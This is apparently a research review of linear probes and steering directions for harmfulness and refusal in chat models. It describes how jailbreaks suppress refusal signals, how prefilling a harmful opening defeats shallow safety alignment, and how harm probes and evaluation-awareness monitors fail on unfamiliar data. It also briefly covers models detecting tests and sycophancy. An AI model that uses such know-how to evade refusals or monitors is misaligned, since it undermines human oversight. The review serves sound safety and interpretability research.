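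They also scored each prompt by how close it was to each cluster, using the last instruction token for harmfulness and the last template token for refusal. Jailbreak prompts had low refusal scores overall, but some kinds still had high harmfulness scores. Similarly, training a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its representation of harmfulness. A probe can therefore still detect harmfulness after refusal has failed, if it reads the right token.

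A probe for harmfulness may still need examples of many kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did. A direction averaged over all categories could therefore fit some of them poorly.

### The inverted-reply test

Clusters show what an activation correlates with, but not whether it affects the model's behavior. Zhao and colleagues therefore took a harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and a refusal direction from the last template token, and steered models with each. The two directions were almost perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet steering with either one made models refuse harmless requests. A model that represents a request as harmful will normally refuse it, so they couldn't distinguish the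 effects of the two directions by looking at ordinary refusals.

To distinguish recognising harm from refusing, the experiment used a question for which the two call for opposite answers. The prompt contains a description of what the user wants, a question about whether this could cause harm, and an instruction to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. A direction that makes the request seem more harmful should push the model towards "Certainly", while one that brings out the language of refusal should push it towards "No".

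| What the user wants | Answer without steering | After steering with the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

For the cake request, adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No". This is weak evidence, because a direction with no effect would give the same result. The bomb request is more informative, because adding the direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which amounts to calling the request harmless. If the direction had mainly represented harm, the answer should have stayed at "Certainly".

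A reader of the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong reasonably objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer. If the refusal direction only produces the word "No" here, it may not represent the decision to decline. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the "refusal rate" they had plotted for this test was the rate of "No" answers. They said the direction may work shallowly, by bringing out words that mean refusal. They expected that without the fixed choice of answers, a steered model would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No".

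The test therefore gives strong evidence that the harmfulness direction affects more than refusal, because it can make a model say "Certainly". The test does not show whether the refusal direction represents a choice to decline or a general tendency towards negative words. Repeating it with neutral labels, such as A for harmful and B for harmless, would help settle this.

### The layer matters as well

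Chua and colleagues extracted directions at the same two prompt positions and found a similar structure in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the two directions were much the same at around layer 12 of 32, where their similarity peaked. They were furthest apart between layers 20 and 28, and were almost perpendicular at layer 27.

In the original work on the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues' selection method picked a direction from layer 12 of Llama-3 8B, a close relative of that model. The direction with the strongest effect on refusal may therefore come from a depth where harmfulness and refusal overlap most. If so, their warning that the direction might represent harm or danger was well founded.

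Layer 27 is in the last fifth of the network, which Arditi and colleagues had excluded, so the separation at the last template token there may arise partly because the model is about to write "I". The upcoming word probably isn't the whole explanation, since the refusal direction at that layer also resembled one that Chua and colleagues had averaged over response tokens.

The same researchers measured three kinds of successful jailbreak at layer 27, and each left a different pattern at the end of the prompt.

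| Kind of jailbreak | Harmfulness at the last instruction token | Refusal at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a character | present | suppressed |
| Rewording the request | suppressed | present |
| Hiding the request in computer code | suppressed | suppressed |

The first row fits the finding that refusal can fail while harmfulness remains readable. The second row is harder to explain, because the reworded requests activated the refusal direction but the model complied anyway. This doesn't match Chua and colleagues' summary of their results, which says that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. For at least some jailbreaks, a strong refusal signal at the last template token doesn't mean that the model will refuse.

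### Which template token works best

The best template token for finding a refusal direction varies between models. In the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied, the best direction came from the last template token (−1) in nine models, from −5 in three and from −2 in one. *What Drives Representation Steering?* followed the same general method in three newer models and found the best positions to be −1, −4 and −8. The table compares some closely related models.

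| Model | Best template position | Layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | −5 | 20 | Arditi and colleagues |
| Yi 34B | −1 | 37 | Arditi and colleagues |
| Gemma 2B | −2 | 10 | Arditi and colleagues |
| Gemma 7B | −1 | 14 | Arditi and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B | −1 | 15 | *What Drives Representation Steering?* |
| Llama-3 8B | −5 | 12 | Arditi and colleagues |
| Llama-3 70B | −5 | 25 | Arditi and colleagues |
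| Llama 3.2 3B | −4 | 12 | *What Drives Representation Steering?* |
| Qwen 3 8B | −8 | 20 | *What Drives Representation Steering?* |

The two Yi models share a template, but their best positions are at opposite ends of it. In the Llama-3 models, position −5 is the marker that ends the user's turn, immediately after the request. The best refusal direction for these models therefore came from the token next to the one where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness, not from the last template token, where they found refusal. In Llama 3.2 3B, it came from one token later, the marker that opens the header.

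These rankings are less precise than they look. For Llama-3 8B, the method chose one of 160 combinations of layer and position by testing them on 32 prompts of each kind. Several others may have been nearly as good, and different prompts might have led to a different choice. The requirement that adding the direction induce refusal also mattered more in some models than in others. In Llama-3 70B, the chosen direction only just met it, as the average odds of a response opening with a refusal were barely better than even.

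The mechanism may also be the same even when the best position differs. The same 2026 study compared refusal vectors from three training methods at the same layer. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but they shared more than about 90% of the model components that carried their effects. Vectors from neighbouring template tokens might also differ in direction yet work in much the same way, though the study didn't test that.

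Davarmanesh and colleagues found that for other traits, such as moods and fears, the choice of token can determine whether steering works at all in Llama-3.1-8B. No fixed choice of token suited all five kinds of concept they tested, so they let the choice vary by layer. They wrote each training prompt with and without an opening instruction that brought out the concept, such as one to play someone who is afraid of marriage. At each layer, they read the template token that drew most strongly on that instruction. This raised the average success rate to 78.2%, from 61.3% for the best single token. The gain was largest for imitating academic experts, where success rose from 54.7% to 78.6%. Information about a concept can therefore be found at different template tokens in different layers. The five kinds of concept didn't include refusal, so it remains unclear how much this approach would improve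 a refusal direction.

### Why refusal gathers around the template

Whether a model refuses appears to depend on template tokens, such as the word "assistant", even though these tokens are the same in every conversation and have no connection with harm. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) call this template-anchored safety alignment in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*. They argue that safety decisions rely too heavily on information gathered in the template region, and they report the pattern across a range of chat models.

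Leong and colleagues also link this reliance to jailbreaks. If a model's safety decision depends on information from a few fixed positions, an attack only has to disrupt the information that reaches them. The adversarial suffix in Qwen 1.8B fits this account, because the request stayed in the prompt while the heads at the last token drew on other tokens. Leong and colleagues found that detaching the safety mechanism from the template region was a promising way to make models more resistant. This suggests that the signal is concentrated there because of how models are trained, and that different training could spread it out.

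Earlier work found a similar concentration in the first few words of the reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave models 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma 7B chat model began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

These openings produced much of the refusal behavior. Qi and colleagues took the base versions of the two models, which had not yet had safety training, and wrote the first words of their replies.

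| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Base models have learned from ordinary text how an apology usually continues, so further training can make them look safe by doing little more than making them start with one.

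Qi and colleagues then checked whether safety training had taken this short cut. They fed the same harmful answers to each model's chat version and to its base version, which had no safety training, and compared the two versions' predictions for every next token. The predictions differed far more at the first few tokens than later in the answer. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies from the chat models rose from near zero to over 50%.

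The researchers called this shallow safety alignment and traced it to the training data. People who write example replies almost never begin with harmful content and then refuse. A model that already opens with a refusal also rarely produces a harmful opening during training, so it is rarely corrected for what it would do after one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds an explanation that applies even when the model trains on whole refusals. The rest of a refusal is easy to predict from its opening, so the model learns little from the later tokens and most of the change occurs in the first ones.

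Shallow alignment is a reason to expect a strong refusal signal at the end of the prompt. The model computes its first response token at the last template token, so if safety training mostly changed the first few response tokens, much of its effect must appear there. The signal may therefore depend on how a model learned to refuse. Qi and colleagues extended the effect of safety training further into the reply by adding training examples that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal, and the end of the prompt might matter less in models trained this way. They also measured the models' predictions, not their activations, so harmfulness could remain readable in the activations of later tokens without having much effect on the output.

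### Predicting refusal before the first token

If the end of the prompt carries a refusal signal, a probe there should be able to predict refusals before the reply begins. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) trained a separate linear probe on the last prompt token at every layer of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-3.6-27B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B is built to classify content as safe or unsafe.

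The data consisted of 4,982 prompts that a model should refuse and 5,000 that it should answer. To keep the probes from relying on superficial cues, such as whether a request was phrased as a question, the researchers had another language model rewrite harmful requests in the style of harmless ones and vice versa. They also grouped prompts with similar meanings and kept each group entirely within either the training or the test data.

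The best probes in the first half of each model were more than 99% accurate.

| Model | Accuracy after the first layer | Best accuracy in the first half | Layer of the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.9% | 99.3% | 10 of 28 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 89.0% | 99.2% | 17 of 36 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 88.2% | 99.5% | 32 of 64 |

The researchers picked the best layer using the same test prompts. This inflates the figures in the third column only slightly, because accuracy was similar across most of the later layers.

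After the first layer, the last prompt token has drawn on the other tokens only once, so its activation can hold little more than a rough mixture of the words in the prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, the probe had already made about four-fifths of its total improvement over the 50% accuracy of guessing by this point, which suggests that vocabulary alone separates most of these prompts. The remaining layers still cut the error rate from about one prompt in 9 to one in 150.

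The probes probably weren't predicting refusal. The labels described the type of prompt and were the same for all three models. Collu and colleagues removed harmful prompts that a safety-trained model didn't refuse, but they didn't label each prompt by what the model under study actually did. They acknowledge that models differ in what they refuse and that this may have contributed to the high accuracy in early layers. The experiment shows that probes at the last prompt token can easily tell harmful requests from harmless ones in this data set. It can't show whether a probe would recognise a harmful request that the model was about to answer. It also can't show how the probes would do on data from other sources, because the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts.

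Zhao and colleagues' four groups of prompts would be a much harder test for a probe trained on Collu and colleagues' data. Such a probe could have learned harmfulness, refusal or both, and its accuracy at predicting refusal on the harmful-but-accepted and harmless-but-refused prompts would show which. A probe that detected harmfulness perfectly would be wrong about refusal on all of those prompts.

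### Choosing a fair prompt position

"Prompt-time" is therefore too broad a category to compare with the response as a whole. If researchers look for harmfulness at the last template token and get better results from the response tokens, that may be because they read the wrong part of the prompt. The last instruction token might have given equally good results. Researchers studying refusal who read only the last instruction token could miss the signal for the coming refusal, which may not yet have formed there.

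The choice of token also affects comparisons between models. Reading position −1 in every model would use the best position for Gemma 7B but miss the best one for Llama-3 8B. A fairer comparison would search several prompt positions and layers for each model and trait, search response positions equally thoroughly, and test the best choices on held-out prompts.

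## Tests of what prompt probes learn

Probes at the end of the prompt are often more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the collections they were trained on. Many of them do far worse on harmful requests from other collections. Researchers have traced much of this failure to the probes' reliance on trigger words, the phrasing of instructions and other signs of where a prompt came from. Most of these faults come from the training data, so a response-time probe trained on the same data is likely to share them.

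### Probes that miss unfamiliar harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the last layer's activation at the last prompt token and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

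On held-out prompts from the same collections, the probes' accuracy was between 98.8% and 100%. The researchers then tested the probes on three collections not used in training: AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain harmful requests, and Dolly, which contains ordinary instructions. The table gives the accuracy of four of the 14 probes.

| Model | Harmful training set | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
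|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The 14 probes had accuracies of 0% to 43% on the unseen harmful sets and 79% to 95% on Dolly. They classified most unfamiliar text as harmless, whether or not it was.

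Using larger models didn't improve the results. Training on BeaverTailsEval worked better than training on ForbiddenQuestions in every model, though the results were still poor. Changing the layer made little difference. In the three models that Wang and colleagues checked, probes on the first layer were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar datasets but caught only 23% to 33% of AdvBench prompts. Activations that early can reflect little beyond the words themselves. Base models gave much the same results as their chat versions, so the probes were probably not detecting anything that safety training had added.

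### Trigger words and the form of a request

Wang and colleagues next trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, on the same familiar collections. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, with most above 95%. The usual test is therefore too easy to show whether the probes were also counting words, since two classifiers can get the same score in different ways.

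A more direct experiment used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions to remove the typical form of an instruction. The table shows accuracy for probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench combined.

| Model | Original requests | Harmless, same grammar | Harmless, rephrased |
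|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

In the middle column, the correct label for the rewrites is "harmless", so the Llama probe's 20.6% accuracy means that it called 79.4% of them malicious. It was responding to something that remained in the requests after the harm was removed.

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because these probes tend to classify unfamiliar text as harmless. Rephrasing makes text less familiar, which alone could make accuracy recover. Rephrasing the harmful originals in the same way would have been a useful check, because a probe that depended on form would start to classify them as harmless. The rewriting prompt also specified harmless words that sounded or looked like the harmful ones, such as "book" for "bomb", which may have made some rewrites odd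 enough for any classifier to mislabel.

Vocabulary also caused errors in the probes. The XSTest collection includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of its harmless questions.

The models did much better than the probes. When the researchers asked three of them whether each prompt was safe, they classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly. A model can therefore identify these requests as harmful even when a probe on its activations can't. But this test used the original requests, so the models might also have relied on trigger words.

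Safety data sets make such shortcuts easy. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that AdvBench and HarmBench overuse phrases such as "step-by-step instructions" and "without getting caught", which a real attacker would be unlikely to write. They also found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-copy elsewhere in the set. At a looser similarity threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. A random split of AdvBench therefore puts close copies of many training prompts into the test set.

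### A misplaced threshold or a lost ranking

Low accuracy can have two causes. All the scores may have shifted, so that most harmful prompts fall below the threshold even though they still score above harmless ones. Moving the threshold would fix that. Or the probe may no longer score harmful prompts above harmless ones, so no threshold works well. The AUC, the usual measure of ranking, is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

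Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, but their Dolly results partly show whether misplaced thresholds explain the probes' errors. The Llama-3.1-8B probe with BeaverTailsEval as its harmful training set flagged 41.7% of AdvBench and 14.0% of Dolly. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, these figures imply an AUC of about 0.73, so the probe still tended to score harmful prompts above harmless ones. The Gemma-3-27B probe with ForbiddenQuestions did worse than guessing, flagging 10.2% of Dolly's harmless prompts and none of HarmBench's harmful ones. In six of the seven models, the ForbiddenQuestions probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench, so a misplaced threshold can't fully explain those probes' errors.

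Probes trained on broader data keep more of their ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B probe on 16 of 17 collections and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each collection. The probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, while flagging 6.8% of harmless prompts. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) ran a similar test on the same model and reported AUCs of 0.983 for AdvBench, where the ranking was nearly intact, and 0.809 for HarmBench. Under the same assumption of normal scores, a lower threshold could catch about 73% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, but would also flag about 27% of harmless prompts. The threshold therefore explains some of the HarmBench misses, but the probe has also lost much of its ability to rank these prompts.

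Even a threshold problem is hard to fix, because the right threshold depends on where the prompts come from. Fomin's best threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.01 for some prompt collections to 0.73 for another. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark.

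### Probes that follow the format

The clearest example of a probe learning format instead of its intended target involves evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Test questions usually come in a fixed layout, such as multiple choice, while real users write freely, so probes that seemed to detect evaluation awareness were detecting the layout.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated prompt format from evaluation context in Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model rewrote real user prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and the first lines of a dialogue benchmark served as free-form test prompts. One probe was trained on the usual contrast between formatted tests and free-form user prompts. A second was trained on all four combinations of format and context, so that format did not predict the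 label. The table shows how often each probe classified prompts as evaluations.

| Probe | Tests, test format | Tests, free-form | User prompts, free-form | User prompts, test format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four combinations | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe's output tracked the prompt's format almost perfectly. Rewriting user prompts in academic language without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe wasn't responding to a formal tone.

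The second probe's success is less conclusive because its training and test prompts came from the same four groups, and all the free-form tests came from a single collection. It may have learned to recognise those sources rather than the idea of being tested.

The reliance on format may also decrease in larger models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked models whether a prompt was a test and why they thought so. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. At around 12 billion parameters, this fell to about 60%, and more of the reasoning concerned the prompt's purpose. These are the models' stated reasons, which may not match what a probe would find in the activations.

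Format can also change what a model does, in which case a probe may be right to respond to it. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with and without the answer options. Llama-3.1-8B refused many of the open questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. The researchers then measured the cosine similarity between prompt activations and a refusal direction. It was about 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that the model usually refused, but about 0.035 for the same questions in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern much more weakly.

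The drop in Llama is correct for predicting refusal, because the model was going to answer. But a team using the same direction to detect hazardous questions would miss nearly all the multiple-choice ones.

### Labels from the source and labels from behaviour

Epifantsev and colleagues computed their direction from prompts that the model had refused and prompts that it had answered. Most of the probes described above instead used labels based on which collection a prompt came from or on what the collection's compilers thought a model should refuse. Those labels are the same for every model, whereas labels based on behaviour can vary, because one model may refuse a request such as "How do I pick a lock?" and another may answer it.

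The two kinds of label disagree on the mismatched prompts that Zhao and colleagues used to separate harmfulness from refusal.

A probe can learn to recognise a prompt's source instead of whether the prompt is malicious. Of the 17 collections that Fomin tested, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A probe that recognises one of these collections can label all of its prompts correctly without assessing any request. The sources are easy to recognise, since a classifier using the last layer's activations identified them correctly 89% of the time.

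Labels based on a model's behaviour also have problems. Behaviour varies from run to run, so Epifantsev and colleagues sampled each open question ten times with Llama and grouped the questions by how often it refused. Refused prompts may also still have distinctive wording. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, all 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals concerned events after the model's training data ended. Nearly every question of that kind named a year, so a probe could do well by detecting the date.

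To check for this, the study compared its refusal probe with four classifiers that used only the question's text, its subject area or its category. The probe beat the best of them by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. When the Qwen comparison was limited to questions about recent events, which dates could separate less easily, the advantage was 9.6 points. In Llama 3.2 3B the advantage was 2.2 points, within the normal variation between test runs, so probes trained on behaviour labels still need to be compared with a text baseline.

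### Why the mean difference picks up topic

The same small-model study compared two directions computed from the same Qwen3-1.7B activations and labels, the difference in means and the direction of a trained probe. They were 63 degrees apart. The difference in means reflected the topic of the questions and how recent their subjects were, while the probe relied more on the upcoming refusal phrase.

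A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose refused and answered questions differ on average by 3 units along a topic component and by 1 unit along a refusal component. Topic varies widely within each group, with a variance of 9, while the refusal component has a variance of only 0.25. The two components vary independently. The difference in means is (3, 1), which points mostly towards topic. The Fisher discriminant divides each difference by its variance and gives

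$$\left(\tfrac{3}{9},\ \tfrac{1}{0.25}\right) \approx (0.33,\ 4),$$

which points almost entirely towards refusal. A trained linear probe tends to make a similar correction.

The correction depends on the training data. It works in this example because topic varies widely within each group and so predicts the label poorly. If every harmful prompt comes from one collection with one style, and every harmless prompt comes from another collection with a different style, then style predicts the label well and a trained probe will use it. The probes in *False Sense of Security* were in this situation, and they failed even though they were not differences in means.

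### Text baselines and matched pairs

A text baseline is a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt and is trained and tested on the same examples as the probe. The probe's margin over this baseline roughly measures what the activations add. Matched pairs make the comparison more demanding by using the same alarming words in harmful and harmless prompts. XSTest does this with questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?".

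Tsatsos combined the two methods for four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The probes read the average activation over the last eight prompt tokens, with no chat template. Each test used question types absent from the training data. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest and tested them on a second benchmark, OR-Bench. Like those in XSTest, OR-Bench's harmless prompts sound harmful, but other people wrote them using a different method.

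| Test | AUC of the probes | AUC of the best text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, new types of question | 0.878 to 0.931 | 0.728 |
| OR-Bench | 0.669 to 0.840 | 0.640 |

On XSTest the probes clearly did more than recognise words, but much of this advantage disappeared on OR-Bench. For Llama-3.1-8B, the remaining 0.03 was within the margin of error. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so they were partly detecting whether a prompt sounded harmful.

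In the earlier failure on XSTest, probes trained on ordinary collections of harmful and harmless prompts flagged up to 80% of its harmless questions. Probes trained on other XSTest questions separated harmful from harmless questions fairly well, though the comparison isn't exact because the experiments used different models and token positions. The prompt activations probably contained a usable distinction that training on the ordinary collections didn't require the probes to learn.

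Matched pairs have limits too. They take care to write, XSTest has only 450 prompts, and the OR-Bench results show that what a probe learns from one style of pair may not carry over to another.

### Leaving out whole collections

Fomin argues that researchers should test a probe on a collection that was not used to train it. The benchmark contained about 105,000 prompts, including ordinary instructions, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as emails. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 with a random split of the data, but 0.912 when each collection was left out of training in turn. The AUC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165 in all four models tested.

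Averages hide much larger failures on individual datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of one collection of prompt injections without having trained on it, while the corresponding probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Random splits did not reveal this difference, since AUCs were above 0.99 for both models.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies for the problem this kind of test reveals, including weighting the collections differently and training the classifier to ignore where a prompt came from. None solved it, and accuracy changed by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. The worst result came from removing the 16 directions that best identified the collections, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect. Information about a prompt's source therefore seems to overlap partly with information about harm. Removing individual features that looked like shortcuts also made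 almost no difference, because other features compensated, so Fomin doesn't claim that those particular shortcuts cause the drop.

Adding more collections hasn't been enough either. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) used 29 collections with Llama-3.1-8B. Its best probe had an average AUC of 0.918 on left-out collections, compared with 0.998 on familiar ones.

Leaving out one collection can still be too lenient a test when a very similar one remains in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, average accuracy on the pair fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Wang and colleagues got similar results with a single harmful training set, although their probes and training data were different.

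### Prompted probing

Models can often classify a request correctly when asked, so researchers have tried asking a model to do this before reading its activations, a method called prompted probing. In 2025, Henk Tillman and Dan Mossing found that adding a task instruction to the prompt helped probes on GPT-4o handle unfamiliar data. David and Fomin tested which part of the instruction matters.

They added a short text after the user's message and trained a probe on the activation at the end of that text. One version told the model to start its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The system discards the added text before the model replies, so it doesn't affect the answer. The table shows the average change in AUC, in hundredths, on nine held-out collections.

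| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| An instruction to classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| An instruction to classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking for a classification helped even when the classes were just "A" and "B" and the text never mentioned harm. The effect was small for Qwen, whose probe was already good. For HarmBench on Llama, the AUC rose from 0.809 to 0.911.

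Naming the classes mattered more when false alarms had to be rare. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, the instruction that named the classes "malicious" and "benign" raised the share of attacks caught on Llama by an average of 19.6 percentage points, while the version with "A" and "B" lowered it by 8.4 points. With the better instruction, the probe still caught only 44.8% of HarmBench, up from 24.2%.

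It isn't clear why a meaningless classification helps. David and Fomin note that it might make any property of the input easier to read, or might only bring out the model's existing representation of harm. Running the same test on an unrelated property, such as the type of task, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Which faults belong to the prompt

Prompted probing shows that some of the weakness comes from the reading position. The requests and training collections were the same, and the ranking improved because the probe read an activation a few tokens later. The model had not generated any text, so part of the advantage a response-time probe might have is available before the reply begins.

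Which existing template token works best can depend on the dataset as well as the model. Fomin mostly took activations from the marker that ends the user's turn. Using the last template token instead raised accuracy from 43% to 65% on HarmBench but lowered it from 71% to 29% on a dataset of emails with hidden instructions.

With any data set, prompt probes also can't predict the outcome of random sampling or detect harm that first appears in the answer to a harmless question.

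Moving the probe to the response does not remove the problems of trigger words, near-copies and recognisable sources. A reply usually repeats the topic and vocabulary of the request, and its activations can draw on the whole prompt. Replies also have distinctive wording of their own. For example, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) studies sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user. A classifier based only on word frequencies in the replies had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97, and probes on the activations were better by only 0.01 to 0.08.

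Activations can add much more than that. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used probes to find mistakes by safety classifiers, which are models that judge whether a prompt and its response are safe. The probes used a classifier's internal state to catch between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items it had missed. Text features of the same prompts and responses caught between 7% and 56%, and were at least 21.6 percentage points worse in every comparison. The probes predicted a classifier's errors rather than harm, so the result doesn't show that ordinary harm probes have the same advantage.

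A fair comparison of prompt and response probes would train both on the same conversations, test them on whole collections held out of training, and compare each probe with a classifier given all the text up to the point where the probe reads activations. Without these text baselines, a response probe could score higher simply because more text is available by then.

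## Directions taken from response tokens, and steering with them

Directions computed from response tokens can steer a model's character, and signs of harm can appear in a reply even when the prompt's activations showed none. It is much less clear that response tokens give a better refusal direction than prompt tokens do. Several studies computed both kinds of direction but did not test them against each other, and a direction computed from written refusals is bound to reflect some of their wording.

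### Early methods

*Representation Engineering* (2023) made an early case for reading activations at response tokens. The paper distinguishes concepts, such as truthfulness, from functions, which are things a model does, such as lying. To find a concept, the researchers asked the model about a piece of text and, by default, read the activations at the last prompt token. To find a function, they read the activations at every response token, because the model has to keep performing the function as it generates each one.

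They ran the same question and answer twice, once with an instruction that called for the function, such as honesty, and once with a reference instruction. If $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the two prompts and $y$ is the answer, the earlier split into prompt, response and combined effects gives

$$h(x^+,y) - h(x^-,y) = a(x^+) - a(x^-) + c(x^+,y) - c(x^-,y).$$

The term for the answer's wording, $b(y)$, cancels because both runs use the same text, leaving the effect of the instructions. The answers came from general instruction data, so the model was reading text that it had not written under either instruction.

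In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) gave the model questions with two possible answers, one of which showed a behaviour such as refusal. They ran each question once with "A" as the answer and once with "B", and recorded the activation at that letter. The steering vector was the difference between the two activations, averaged over many questions.

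The prompt's own effect cancels here, but the answer letters always differ. If the refusing option were usually "A", the vector would partly encode the difference between "A" and "B". Activations separated by letter in every data set, which the researchers called letter clustering. They therefore also looked for separation by behaviour, which emerged about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in Llama 2 7B, it appeared suddenly at layer 10.

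In Llama 2 13B, the average probability of the refusing option on 50 held-out questions was 0.78. Adding the vector raised it to 0.86 and subtracting it lowered it to 0.56. When a system prompt already encouraged refusal, adding the vector lowered the probability slightly, from 0.95 to 0.92. The vectors also changed open-ended answers, so a direction taken from activations at a single answer letter can also affect ordinary text.

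### Response averaging

Several 2026 studies of character traits instead average over whole answers that the model generates. They adapt a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2025 for persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, give a clear example for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B:

1. They wrote five instructions that encourage altruism and five that discourage it.
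2. They had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas under each instruction, which gave 500 answers.
3. Another language model scored each answer for altruism from 0 to 100. They kept only pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50.
4. They ran the finished answers back through the model and averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer.
5. They subtracted the non-altruistic average from the altruistic one in each pair, then averaged these differences.

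Adding the resulting vector at layer 20 changed the model's behavior as well as its language. In a game where it could share \$100 with another player, it gave away \$15 on average without steering and up to \$55 with steering.

*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes sampling three answers to each of 40 questions and choosing the layer that brought out the trait most strongly while keeping the text coherent. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies response averaging to 53 traits. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) averages only over the text after the reasoning trace.

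The three designs control for different things.

| Design | What differs between the two runs | What cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in *Representation Engineering* | the instruction | the wording of the answer |
| Contrastive activation addition | the answer letter | the prompt |
| Response averaging | the instruction and the whole answer | only the user's question |

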